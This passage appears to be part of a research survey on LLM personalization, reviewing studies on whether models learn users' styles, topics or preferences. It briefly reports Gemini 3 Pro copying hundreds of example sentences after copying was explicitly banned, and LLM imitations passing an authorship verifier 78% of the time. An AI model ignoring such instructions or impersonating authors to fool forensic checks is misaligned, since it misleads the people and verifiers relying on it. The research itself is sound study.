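Matching on topic can also remove evidence of preferences. In film tagging, the possible labels include "thought-provoking" and "classic", which express a judgement as well as a subject. Even a news category may reflect what someone cares about. Robin might write about ticket prices out of concern for fairness, and a history matched on that topic would probably include articles by other people with the same concern. If the model does as well with their articles as with Robin's, it may still be using a preference, but one that Robin shares with others. The small gaps in the news task therefore show that the model gained little from anything unique to the user, but not that it learned no preferences.

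*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) studies a task where people who write about similar topics can disagree. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The model sees a post and ten replies and must rank the reply that earned a delta near the top. Since all ten replies respond to the same post, knowing the poster's usual topics helps little. The poster didn't write any of the replies either, so a model cannot succeed just by matching the poster's writing style.

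Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter for each author on past posts and the replies that had persuaded that author, and added reasoning based on a written profile of the author. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the correct reply ranked first 22.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% without personalization. They then replaced the author's profile and adapter with another author's. Performance fell on every measure, and the drop was largest when the other author had written the most similar posts. With less similar authors, performance partly recovered.

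This result is the reverse of the one on the news task, where similar users' histories did the least harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people may write about the same subjects but find different arguments convincing. An adapter from a similar author would then make the model confidently apply the wrong preferences, while one from a very different author would have little effect, leaving the model to rely on general knowledge. The difference between the tasks supports this explanation, because a shared topic helps predict a news category but not which of ten replies will persuade someone.

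The evidence for it is still limited. The test has only 133 posts by 41 authors, so a single post changes the rate of correct first choices by about 0.75 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had also removed posts on which two models did well without any history, and one of those was the eight-billion-parameter model they later personalized. This lowers the score without personalization and makes the gain look larger, though it is less of a problem when comparing one author's profile with another's.

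The adapters may also have learned something simpler than which arguments persuade each author, such as how strongly the author favours long replies. Replies that earned a delta averaged 200 tokens, while the others averaged 106. A preference for length would be a style preference, though still specific to the author.

Model size limits all of these findings. The news experiments used models of at most three billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues tested none above 14 billion, and even the 30-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Histories of six articles also provide little evidence of a lasting preference. A stronger model with years of someone's posts might learn more about that person, but it could also use more topics and writing habits.

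## Does personalized text reproduce its author's style?

The claim that personalization methods learn only how users write assumes that they do learn users' writing styles. An assistant that has learned Robin's style should be able to write a new post that an authorship model would attribute to Robin. An assistant that fails this test could still have learned something about Robin's style, because a model may recognize habits that it cannot reproduce. But failure would make imitation a weaker explanation of high scores on writing tasks.

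### PersonalBench

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) ran this test on 50 people who blogged between 1999 and 2004. An LLM condensed each of five posts per blogger into a neutral summary of one or two sentences. Qwen 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, then wrote a new post from each summary under each of four conditions, for 1,000 posts in total.

In the control condition, the model received only the summary. One personalization method added five of the blogger's posts, another added a written profile of the blogger's style, and a third added sample posts contrasted with posts by three other bloggers. The contrastive method also supplied figures such as average sentence length and the most frequent function words.

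Sawant mainly measured the cosine similarity between the LUAR embedding of five generated posts and that of five real posts by the target blogger. To interpret these scores, Sawant also compared human posts with each other. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, which serves as a ceiling, and sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626, which serves as a floor. LUAR distinguished same-blogger pairs from different-blogger pairs with an AUC of 0.96 when each set had five posts.

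The table shows these scores beside three others. An LLM judge checked each post for five of the blogger's style traits and separately judged whether the post and a real one could have been written by the same person. The last column compares the frequencies of 60 function words. The two human baselines in that column come from an earlier version of the study, Sawant (2026), *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*.

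| Text compared with the target blogger's posts | LUAR | Share of traits present | Judged same author | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no personalization | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Generated, example posts | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Generated, style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Generated, contrastive | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
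| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

On LUAR, every kind of generated post was less similar to the target's writing than posts by a random other blogger. The best method scored 0.024 higher than the control, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.02.

Yet the generated posts differed by target blogger. LUAR distinguished pairs with the same target from pairs with different targets with an AUC of 0.918. The average similarity was 0.932 between posts generated for the same blogger and 0.858 between posts generated for different bloggers. Between generated and real posts, it was only 0.522.

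These results are compatible. Suppose the model writes slightly shorter sentences for Robin than for Sam. The drafts are easy to sort by person, but they also share many features of the model's style that neither Robin's nor Sam's own writing has. In the study, posts generated for two different people were more alike than two sets of real posts by one person.

Sawant takes the AUC of 0.918 as a sign that personalization has some effect, but topic could partly explain that score. The summaries came from each blogger's own posts, so the posts generated for one blogger shared that blogger's subjects, and LUAR is sensitive to content. Topic could also explain much of the small difference between generated posts' scores against their target blogger and against other bloggers, which averaged 0.497 and 0.459 over all four conditions. The control posts, written without any information about the blogger's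 style, already scored 0.484 against their target.

### Does LUAR simply penalize machine text?

LUAR was trained only on human Reddit posts, so its low scores might reflect machine origin more than a failure to match the blogger. Sawant's earlier version argues that a model that only detected machine text could not sort generated posts by the blogger they imitate. It also points out that posts by Qwen 3 had a similarity of 0.753 to posts by another model, GLM-4, which is lower than the similarity between posts by the same model but higher than that between generated and real posts. These arguments show that LUAR responds to more than machine origin, but not how much of the distance between generated and human text comes from machine origin.

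The format differed too. The model wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary, while the bloggers wrote whatever they liked. One real post was a list of links to entries from a year earlier. The model's version based on a style profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected in general terms on how time flies.

For these reasons, the gap between the generated posts and the human floor is hard to interpret. The comparison with the control posts is more informative because they were also machine-generated and had the same format. Personalization raised the score by at most 0.024, less than a fifth of the 0.130 difference between same-blogger and different-blogger scores. On this evidence, prompting moved Qwen 3 only slightly towards the target's style.

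GLM-4 gave a similar result in a smaller test with ten bloggers. No method reached the floor, although the choice of method mattered more, with scores ranging from 0.417 to 0.576.

The function-word scores seem to contradict the LUAR scores, since even the control matched the bloggers about as well as their own other posts did. Sawant suggests that LLMs use function words at average rates. A text with average rates is fairly close to almost everyone's writing, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model imitated anyone in particular.

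The three scores were almost uncorrelated across the 1,000 generated posts. The correlation was 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and the function-word score, and 0.067 between the trait and function-word scores. Sawant concludes that the three measure different things. Noise may also have lowered the correlations, since LUAR is much less reliable on single posts, with an AUC of 0.76. Which method appears best depends on the measure. The style profile came first on traits and function words, the contrastive method on the same-author question, and the example posts on LUAR.

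### Prompts that quote the author, and judges that reward their own checklist

PersonalBench also exposed a fault that could affect other benchmarks. Its first prompts used the opening sentence of the real post instead of a summary, so the model could copy the blogger's vocabulary, punctuation and tone. With these prompts, the judge accepted 50% of the control posts as the blogger's, compared with 22% when the prompts were neutral summaries.

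The leak also reversed the measured effect of adding example posts. Adding them lowered the trait score by 0.080 relative to the control when the prompts were opening sentences, but raised it by 0.049 when the prompts were summaries. A benchmark that quotes the user in its prompts can therefore make a personalization method look useless, because the unpersonalized model already has a sample of the user's style.

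The other fault is circularity. To build its checklist, the judge read ten posts by a blogger and listed five distinctive traits. Similarly, in the profile method, an LLM read up to ten posts and described their style. The model then wrote text to match that description, and the judge checked it for the kind of features that LLMs tend to identify.

As a result, posts based on a profile showed 54% of the listed traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. A blogger's own posts should match their style best, so the trait score partly measures how well the model follows a description. The checklist was also unstable. When the judge drew it up three times for each of ten bloggers, the overlap between two versions for the same blogger averaged 0.22, where 1 means identical lists.

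The same-author question also has a problem, because the judge accepted only 30% of the bloggers' real posts. That is lower than the 36% it accepted from the contrastive method, although the intervals overlap.

### News and email compared with blogs and forums

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on writing by 400 people, who wrote news, emails, Reddit posts or blogs. In each test, a model received five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of the sixth. Four of the models also did the task without the five example texts.

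The researchers trained attribution and verification models on human texts from each genre. The verification model compared each generated text with the original text that had been summarized. The attribution model picked the five most likely authors, and the result counted as correct if the target author was among them. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash as percentages.

| Genre | Verified as same author: no examples | With five examples | Target among top five: no examples | With five examples |
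|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (50 authors) | 93.9 | 97.4 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Email (150) | 86.0 | 96.4 | 28.9 | 59.6 |
| Reddit (100) | 53.3 | 65.9 | 19.1 | 35.6 |
| Blogs (100) | 10.4 | 21.3 | 19.6 | 44.3 |

Wang, Tripto and their co-authors conclude that the models imitate structured genres fairly well and informal ones badly. But for news, the models did nearly as well without any examples of the journalist's writing. The researchers attribute such scores largely to topic, since each journalist covers distinct subjects. For example, if the summary given to the model is about a company's earnings, that alone may identify the reporter.

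Email offers better evidence of imitation, because five examples doubled the rate at which the attribution model identified the target author. The rate for blogs rose by a similar proportion from a lower starting point. Even so, the model placed the right author in its top five for 79.8% of real emails and 95.5% of real blog posts, so most of the imitations fell well short of real writing.

The blog imitations do much better on another measure. The researchers built a profile of each author from countable features of vocabulary, syntax and psychological word use. In a follow-up with three models, the generated blog posts were closer to the target's profile than to other bloggers' profiles 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for real posts. Some of these features may depend on subject matter, and the researchers did not report the follow-up figure for posts written without examples. The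 result does show that generated text can match many measurable features of a style but still fail a verifier trained on whole texts.

Accuracy changed little as the number of examples rose from two to ten. A user who pastes in twice as many old posts is therefore unlikely to get a much closer imitation, at least from these models.

### Forensic tests

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could imitate an author's style without help from topic. They had it rewrite one text, by someone other than the target authors, in the style of each target, so the content was the same for all of them. They did this separately for emails, text messages and tweets, with four kinds of prompt, and tested the results with six authorship verification methods.

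The methods mostly rejected the imitations, including the emails, which seems to conflict with the 96% in the previous table. Zeng and Nini point out that the earlier study used a custom verifier, while they used established ones. The difference in content could matter as much. Each generated email in the earlier study retold the email it was compared with, whereas here the content came from someone else.

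Elaborate prompts did not reliably beat a one-sentence instruction to imitate the examples. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote its own checklist of the target author's habits. In another, it proposed several plans and drafts and voted on the best.

LUAR rejected the imitations more reliably than it rejected texts written by other people. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used more varied words and repeated itself less than the human writers did, and they suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine text. This supports the objection to reading too much into PersonalBench's human floor.

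Wang's survey describes other tests with mixed results. Ishihara compared ChatGPT imitations of 300 Amazon reviewers with the reviewers' own texts. On the error measure used, a method that provides no information scores 1. The imitations scored between 0.97 and 1.00, compared with 0.68 for human texts, so they provided almost no evidence of the imitated reviewer's authorship.

Imitations of famous writers kept more of the style that identifies an author. A classifier identified the correct author for 96.6% of French literary texts and the intended author for 66.4% of LLM imitations. For imitations of Proust, the rate was 84.4% with a Mistral model and 49.0% with a GPT model. Models may have seen a lot of Proust's writing in training, an advantage they would not have with Robin.

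In fan fiction, LLMs impersonating a specific author got past a verifier 78% of the time. Wang relates differences in such results to the rewriting method, since optimizing a text against a target style is a stronger attack than asking for an imitation. The failures of ordinary prompts therefore do not show the limit of what LLMs can do.

### Newer models

PersonalBench used mid-sized open models, and the GPT-4o studies used a model that is now old. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were unusually consistent in style. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different type of product.

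An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the example reviews was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs in the full collection. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the examples, and explicitly banning copying reduced this only to 690. By comparison, one half of the reviewers' own texts had 58 exact matches with the other half. In one case, Gemini took a sentence about how hard it would be to convince Fitbit to add a feature and replaced the company's name with "the developers".

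Copying and imitation are hard to separate completely, because stock phrases are part of a person's style. Most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. A model that reuses no phrases from the examples may lose some of the repetition that makes the writer recognizable.

Claude Opus 4.5 copied little and came second. Its average distance from the examples was 0.377, close to the 0.371 between two different people and far from the 0.197 between texts by the same person. Its reviews were about as close to the target as another person's would be, which is closer than the models in PersonalBench got. The corpora differ, but this could mean that some newer models write more like people in general without writing much more like the person they are imitating.

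Reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate, and this pattern was clear for five of the six models. Because the study selected consistent reviewers, its success rates may be too high for ordinary users. The rates may be too low for current systems, as stronger models have appeared since January.

### Scoring content and style separately

Better evaluation would help to establish what a method has imitated. *ExPerT*, by Salemi and colleagues, compares a generated text with the user's own text on the same task:

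1. An LLM divides each text into the points it makes and the sentences that support them.
2. For every point in one text, the LLM looks for a matching point in the other.
3. For each match, it decides whether the supporting sentences agree in content and, separately, whether they agree in style. Each decision is worth 0 or 1, and the default score is their average. Points without a match score 0.
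4. The average over the generated text's points is the precision, P, and the average over the user's points is the recall, R. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

To test this, annotators saw two generated texts and chose the one closer to the user's text in content and style. ExPerT matched the majority choice 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best existing methods and 50% for ROUGE-L, which is no better than chance. The comparison used only 100 cases, all chosen because the measures gave conflicting results, so ROUGE-L may do better on typical cases. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on word overlap, such as LongLaMP.

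ExPerT's content decisions alone agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and its style decisions alone agreed 62% of the time. Either the annotators gave more weight to content or the LLM was worse at judging style. A combined score could therefore rise mostly because a text makes the right points, so researchers studying style imitation should report content and style scores separately.

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, 2025) tested whether common measures can detect style at all. They used each measure to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. The table shows the accuracy of three of the measures.

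| Measure | Right genre or wrong genre | Right author or wrong author, same genre | LLM text with or without a style sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The last column represents the comparison that personalization studies usually make, and the style embedding did little better than chance on it. But this test assumes that the text written with a style sample is closer to the author's style. If the model failed to imitate the sample, a measure that detected no difference would be right, yet the test would count about half of its choices as errors. The low scores could therefore reflect poor measures, poor imitation or both.

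Jangra and colleagues recommend combining several measures, because combinations generally outperformed the individual measures. Sawant argues against averaging measures that disagree, since some of them may be measuring something else. Separate scores are more useful for determining what a method has learned, because a combined score could hide a gain that comes entirely from content.

These measures may not capture what users notice. In a study that Wang cites, people edited an LLM's drafts, and their edits brought the texts closer to their unassisted writing, as measured by LUAR. But the correlation between that similarity and how personal the texts seemed to them was only 0.244. Neither measure shows whether they wanted a closer match.

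### Training on a user's texts

PersonalBench, *Catch Me If You Can?*, and the tests by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara all used prompting, so the models kept their own writing habits, which worked against the examples. An adapter like those of Tan and colleagues, trained on Robin's posts, might reproduce Robin's style much better. Sawant expects that closing the gap will probably require this kind of training.

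The gains that Tan and colleagues reported on LaMP do not show that an adapter learns Robin's style, because it could achieve them by learning which subjects Robin writes about. To test this, researchers could have the adapted model write about a subject absent from Robin's history, check the result for copied sentences, and compare it with text from an adapter trained on Sam's posts.

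## Can models infer a style preference that differs from how the user writes?

An adapter that reproduced Robin's slang perfectly would still be a poor adviser. To advise Robin well, a method has to identify Robin's style and then write in a different one. How much this matters in practice depends on how many people want a style other than their own.

### Do people want their own style back?

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) collected 314 conversations between crowd workers and GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of them the model listened to an emotional experience, and in the other half it taught the worker about a topic such as the piano. The researchers told the model to match the worker's style, told it to use a different style, or said nothing about style. Afterwards the workers rated how much they liked the conversation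 and how similar the model's style was to their own.

The two ratings had a correlation of 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the informational ones, which suggests that people like their own style. But outside annotators also rated the similarity of style in 96 of the conversations, and their ratings hardly predicted what the workers liked. The correlations were −0.19 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 0.28 for the second figure.)

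The gap has at least two possible explanations. The annotators agreed poorly with one another, so their ratings may have been too noisy to predict anything. Workers who enjoyed a conversation may also have given high marks for everything, including similarity. How much they liked a conversation correlated just as strongly with how empathetic (0.74) or engaging (0.80) they found the model.

In one conversation, the worker began formally but drifted towards the casual tone of the model, which used "Ah" and "huh". The annotators rated the pair's similarity 4.33 out of 5, while the worker rated it 2, perhaps because the worker had noticed having to adapt.

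*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models strongly adjust their style to the conversation, even without a personalization method. A reply that resembles the user's writing is therefore weak evidence that such a method has worked.

People might care more about their own style when a text goes out under their name. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people, who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some texts, participants listed the details they wanted to include, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and participants edited it until it sounded like them. They wrote the other texts alone.

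Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other participants' styles, as measured by LUAR. But the edited texts remained much closer to LLM writing than to what the same person had written alone. The participants didn't seem to notice, and on average they considered the edited texts as representative of their style as the texts they had written themselves.

The correlation of 0.244 in the previous section comes from this study. It relates participants' ratings of how well a text captured their style to the text's LUAR similarity to their unassisted writing. The same ratings correlated at 0.774 with willingness to use the text. As in the dialogue study, approval was associated with perceived similarity, which was only loosely related to an outside measure.

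LUAR may have failed to capture what mattered to participants, or participants may have overlooked traces of the LLM. The measure was also imperfect because it compared each edited text with only two unassisted texts, written for different tasks. But LUAR was better than five other versions and models at matching participants' unassisted texts, so the choice of embedding is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A method that raises LUAR similarity may therefore do little to make a text feel more like the user's own.

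### People who prefer another style

Some people clearly prefer a style that differs from how they write. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants answered hard questions about short videos with help from two simulated assistants, one using Standard American English and the other using the participant's own variety.

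The speakers of African American English preferred the Standard English assistant, trusted it more, and accepted its suggestions more often. Speakers of Queer slang also relied more on the Standard English assistant, but they had no significant preference between it and the assistant that used slang, which gave them a stronger sense of social presence. A method that copied users' language would thus have displeased many people in the first group and had a mixed effect in the second.

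People can find it offensive when an outsider adopts their way of speaking, and the result may reflect the same objection to a machine doing so, rather than a dislike of the variety itself. Either way, the users' writing would have been a poor guide to the replies they wanted.

*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a similar split in six dialects of English. Native speakers compared two kinds of reply in their dialect, one written as a user might write and the other adapted to the role of an assistant. They favoured the assistant version in 80.65% of cases and the user version in 4.23%. They were asked how a model *should* respond, so their answers may reflect ideas about what is proper as well as personal taste. Still, people can want an assistant to use their dialect without wanting it to write as they do.

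These findings complicate evaluation. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) points out that chat models reply in Standard English by default, even to people who write in African American English or Singlish. A model could therefore give many of these users the style they prefer without inferring anything about them. If Robin receives a formal answer, the model may be answering everyone formally.

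### Arbitrary Preference Mapping

Spohn and colleagues designed the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark so that neither a default style nor a copy of the user's style has an advantage on average. The benchmark represents each simulated user with two lists of numbers.

The vector **a** records how the user writes. It has one entry for each of ten attributes, such as enthusiastic, verbose, unpolished and anxious. An entry is +1 if the user has the attribute, −1 if the user has its opposite, and 0 if the attribute plays no role. In the main experiments, each user has one nonzero entry.

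Each of the ten entries in the vector **p** records the user's preference on one response principle, such as persuasive, elaborate, casual or gentle. A positive entry means the user wants replies to follow the principle, and a negative entry means the user wants them to avoid it.

A matrix C connects the two:

**p** = C**a**

The benchmark draws C at random and hides it from the methods under test. In the default version, C pairs each attribute with one principle and gives the pair a random sign. Here is a small example with two attributes and two principles:

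| C | Enthusiastic | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | +1 | 0 |
| Elaborate | 0 | −1 |

An enthusiastic user has **a** = (1, 0), so **p** = (1, 0), and likes persuasive replies. A dry writer has **a** = (−1, 0) and dislikes persuasive replies. A verbose user has **a** = (0, 1) and **p** = (0, −1), and so wants replies that are not elaborate. Robin would be an unpolished writer in a run where C links "unpolished" to "casual" with a minus sign.

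An LLM creates each user's history by rewriting neutral prompts the way that user writes. For the enthusiastic user, a plain request might become one that starts with "Hey there" and says how excited the user is. The history contains only prompts, with no ratings or statements of what the user likes.

To score a reply y, an LLM judge rates how strongly it follows each principle. If Jⱼ(y) is the rating for principle j, the reward is

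r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y).

Suppose a reply gets 8 for persuasiveness. It earns a reward of 8 with the enthusiastic user and −8 with the dry one.

### Why a model that ignores the history averages zero

Spohn and colleagues prove that a model without access to the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. They assume that every entry of C has a mean of zero, and that C is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the reply. The proof has four steps:

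1. Substitute **p** = C**a** into the reward. This gives r = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y), a sum with one term for every pair of a principle j and an attribute i.
2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each term can be treated separately.
3. Because C is independent of everything else in the term, the expected value splits into a product, E[Cⱼᵢ] · E[aᵢ Jⱼ(y)].
4. The first factor is zero by assumption. Every term is therefore zero, and so is their sum.

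The judge appears only in the second factor. If it rates every reply highly for persuasiveness, this helps in runs where users like persuasive replies and hurts equally in runs where they dislike them.

A related theorem covers comparisons between two unpersonalized replies. If C**a** is as likely to take any value as its opposite, each reply wins half the time, counting ties as half a win. This is because reversing all the preferences turns every win into a loss, and the reversed preferences are equally likely.

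The argument applies beyond the stated theorem because it requires only that the reply be independent of C. To average above zero, a method must therefore learn something about C. A model that read the whole history and copied the user's style perfectly would still average zero, as would one that relied on stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like.

During training, a method can learn how users' writing relates to their preferences, because all users in a run share the same C and the method can collect scores for candidate replies from up to 4,000 training users. For example, it may learn that users who write enthusiastically give persuasive replies high scores, and then apply that pattern to 1,000 new users whose prompts sound enthusiastic.

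### How easily a judge sees personalization

Spohn and colleagues also ran a test that shows why such precautions are necessary. They told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. A judge with no description of the user then rated how personalized the replies were, and the average rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. Ratings of overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so the higher personalization ratings don't just reflect better replies.

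Giving the judge a description of the user reduced the effect. With a randomly chosen set of attributes, the judge's average rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48. But the judge then rated a much smaller Qwen model 3.41, although neither model knew anything about the user. The ratings therefore still partly reflected quality.

The researchers then had the judge rate each principle separately and reversed a random half of the ratings, which imitates the random signs in C. All the models and instructions now averaged between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the neutral value of 5.5.

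### Which methods beat the baseline

The table shows the win-loss ratio for each method. This is the number of users for whom the personalized reply received a higher reward than an unpersonalized one, divided by the number for whom it received a lower reward. Each ratio is an average over ten random choices of C.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
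| Retrieval, with example replies | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Soft prompt | 1.00 | not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing did best with both models. For each training user, the researchers generated replies that followed each principle and replies that violated it, then identified which principle changed the score most. That principle, and whether to follow or avoid it, became the style label that the router learned to predict and pass on as an instruction.

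A ratio of 1.79 means that the routed reply won about 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. An oracle given the user's true strongest preference won about 74%. The oracle shows how much a single correct style instruction can achieve, so the gap mostly reflects wrong predictions. The oracle isn't a strict upper limit, though, since the router had a higher ratio (3.78 to 3.23) when the researchers cut the benchmark to four attributes and four principles.

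The router improved with more data. Its ratio rose from 1.23 to 1.79 as the number of training users grew from 500 to 4,000, and from 1.52 to 2.21 as each history grew from one prompt to four. Longer histories should not have helped if the router had only been exploiting the judge's general preferences.

Personalization had a cost, however. With routing, Qwen's accuracy on a test of bias about age fell by 14 percentage points from 92.9%.

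### Why retrieval finds users with the same topics

A new user's history shows no preferred replies, so the retrieval methods in APM find the three training users whose prompts are most similar to the new user's. They then give the model examples of replies those users liked and disliked.

This works only if similar users have similar preferences. The search uses a general text encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together. If Robin asks about a football match, the nearest neighbour may be someone who asks about the same match in long, polished sentences. In APM, the subject of a prompt is unrelated to the user's preferences, so that neighbour's preferences don't help predict Robin's.

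Spohn and colleagues tried to correct this by having an LLM describe each user's style and searching for similar descriptions. With four prompts per user, this raised reward by an average of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for searching with the prompts themselves. With only one prompt, it raised reward by 0.05, compared with 0.18. A style description seems to need more text than a single prompt to be useful.

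Topic cannot be the only problem, because neither version helped Llama. A model also has to infer the new user's preferences from the neighbours' examples or summaries, and Llama, the smaller model, may not have managed this.

The soft prompt depends on the same kind of encoder. It turns the encoder's vector for a user's history into an extra input for the language model. It is trained together with an adapter on replies that users liked and disliked. Spohn and colleagues attribute its failure to noisy training and to vectors that mostly encode meaning. If the vector contains little information about how someone writes, later training can learn little about their style from it.

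### What a positive score shows

The router's result is good evidence that, for simulated users, a method can use a person's writing style to infer a different style that they prefer. Neither copying the user's style nor relying on stereotypes can explain an average gain, because the links between writing style and preferred style are random.

But the router learns the link between writing style and preference from other people. If most unpolished writers in the training data dislike casual replies, it can serve Robin well. If most of them like casual replies and Robin is an exception, it will get Robin wrong, and nothing in Robin's prompts would correct the mistake. APM tests whether a method can discover what people who write in a certain way tend to want, but not whether it can discover that an individual differs from them, which would take evidence such as Robin's own choices or complaints.

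The writing styles are also easier to recognize than real ones. "Nervous about" is more than 6,000 times as common in prompts by "anxious" users as in prompts by users without that attribute, and "tech savvy" is about 190 times as common in prompts by "tech-savvy" users. A classifier can detect such phrases without recognizing subtler features of style, and real users seldom state their traits this directly.

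These attributes also differ from the kind of style that authorship research studies. Wang distinguishes attributes such as formality from the choices a writer repeats across texts, and notes that recognizing one well does not show that a model can recognize the other. A router can therefore do well on APM without learning any user's recurring choices.

Finally, the methods choose from a supplied list of the ten principles, so they never have to discover a new kind of preference. All ten concern the manner of a reply, so the benchmark does not test values.

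### Do random links throw away useful information?

One could object that real preferences are not random. If people who write long messages usually like long replies, an assistant should use that correlation, and a benchmark that removes it may penalize a sensible method.

There is some evidence that how people write indicates what they like. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 conversations between people and LLMs, and found that people who wrote more toxic prompts also rated toxic replies higher.

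*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The topics and style of a user's prompts, taken together, helped predict these rankings, but the result does not show how much writing style contributed. The rankings are also noisy, as some users had cast as few as 25 votes across up to 20 models.

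The objection limits what a low APM score means, because a method that relies on real regularities might score zero and still please most of its users. But the score would correctly show that the method's assumptions were built in rather than learned from feedback. Methods can still use regularities under APM, since the shared C is itself a regularity, but they have to learn it.

Methods that rely on assumptions about users work poorly for people who don't fit them. Basoah and colleagues found that speakers of African American English preferred an assistant that didn't write the way they do, though a designer might have assumed the opposite from their writing. APM shows whether a method can work without such an assumption, and a test on real users would show how often the assumption holds.

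### Training against style-only examples

A user can also state a style preference outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it, but it is difficult to follow the instruction without losing what is personal to the user. *Styles + Persona-plug = Customized LLMs* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PsPLUG, a method that tries to separate a user's persona from a requested style. It defines the persona as the difference between what the user writes and what an unpersonalized model writes in response to the same request.

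PsPLUG learns from pairs of texts. The preferred one, y⁺, is the user's own text. The other, y⁻, comes from a model that received the task and a style instruction, such as "concise and formal", but no information about the user. Training then lowers the loss

−log σ(β[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and s(y) is the log-probability of a text under the personalized model minus its log-probability under the original one. The loss falls when personalization raises the probability of the user's text more than that of the style-only text. Only a small add-on changes, which includes a vector computed from the user's history. A developer can multiply this vector by a number α, so that α = 0 removes the user's influence and values above 1 strengthen it.

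Comparing two texts that answer the same request is meant to isolate what is personal to the user. However, the user wrote y⁺ without seeing the style instruction, so the texts can also differ in whether they follow it. Suppose the instruction asks for formal English and Robin's real post is in slang. The pair then differs in formality as well as in Robin's opinions and habitual words, and training rewards the move from formal English to slang, which is the opposite of what Robin wants from an assistant. Some of the difference may also be common to all users, because a human wrote one text and a machine wrote the other.

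The results on LaMP are ambiguous in the same way. Song and colleagues asked models for scholarly titles in a warm, humorous style and compared the output with the researchers' real titles. Adding this instruction lowered the unpersonalized model's ROUGE-1 score from 0.426 to 0.248, while PsPLUG's score rose from 0.463 to 0.476. PsPLUG may have preserved the researcher's persona despite the instruction, or it may have largely ignored the instruction. A model that wrote an ordinary title would also score well, because the real titles were not written to be warm or humorous.

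Song and colleagues had an LLM and five people rate paraphrased tweets to check whether the output followed the instructions. PsPLUG received the highest style scores for all four styles tested, which suggests that it doesn't ignore instructions in general. But they rated only tweets, so the ratings don't show what happened with the titles. And since the user's own text remains the target throughout, the persona that PsPLUG preserves could consist entirely of topics and writing habits.

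## Do models follow a user's values when style points the other way?

APM does not test values, which are hard to study because they usually occur together with other features. Suppose Robin picks a fair, formal reply over an unfair, casual one twenty times in a row. Robin may care about fairness or may only like formal English, and the choices fit both explanations equally well. To find out which is right, a researcher has to have Robin choose between a fair reply in slang and an unfair one in formal English.

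### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test for LLMs. They call values "deep" because people endorse them on reflection, and contrast them with "shallow" preferences, which people merely happen to have. The test works as follows:

1. Take two values, v₁ and v₂, and two opposite surface features, s₁ and s₂.
2. Show the model a list of past choices by one simulated user. Each choice is between two AI tools, one that combines v₁ with s₁ and one that combines v₂ with s₂. The user always picks the first combination.
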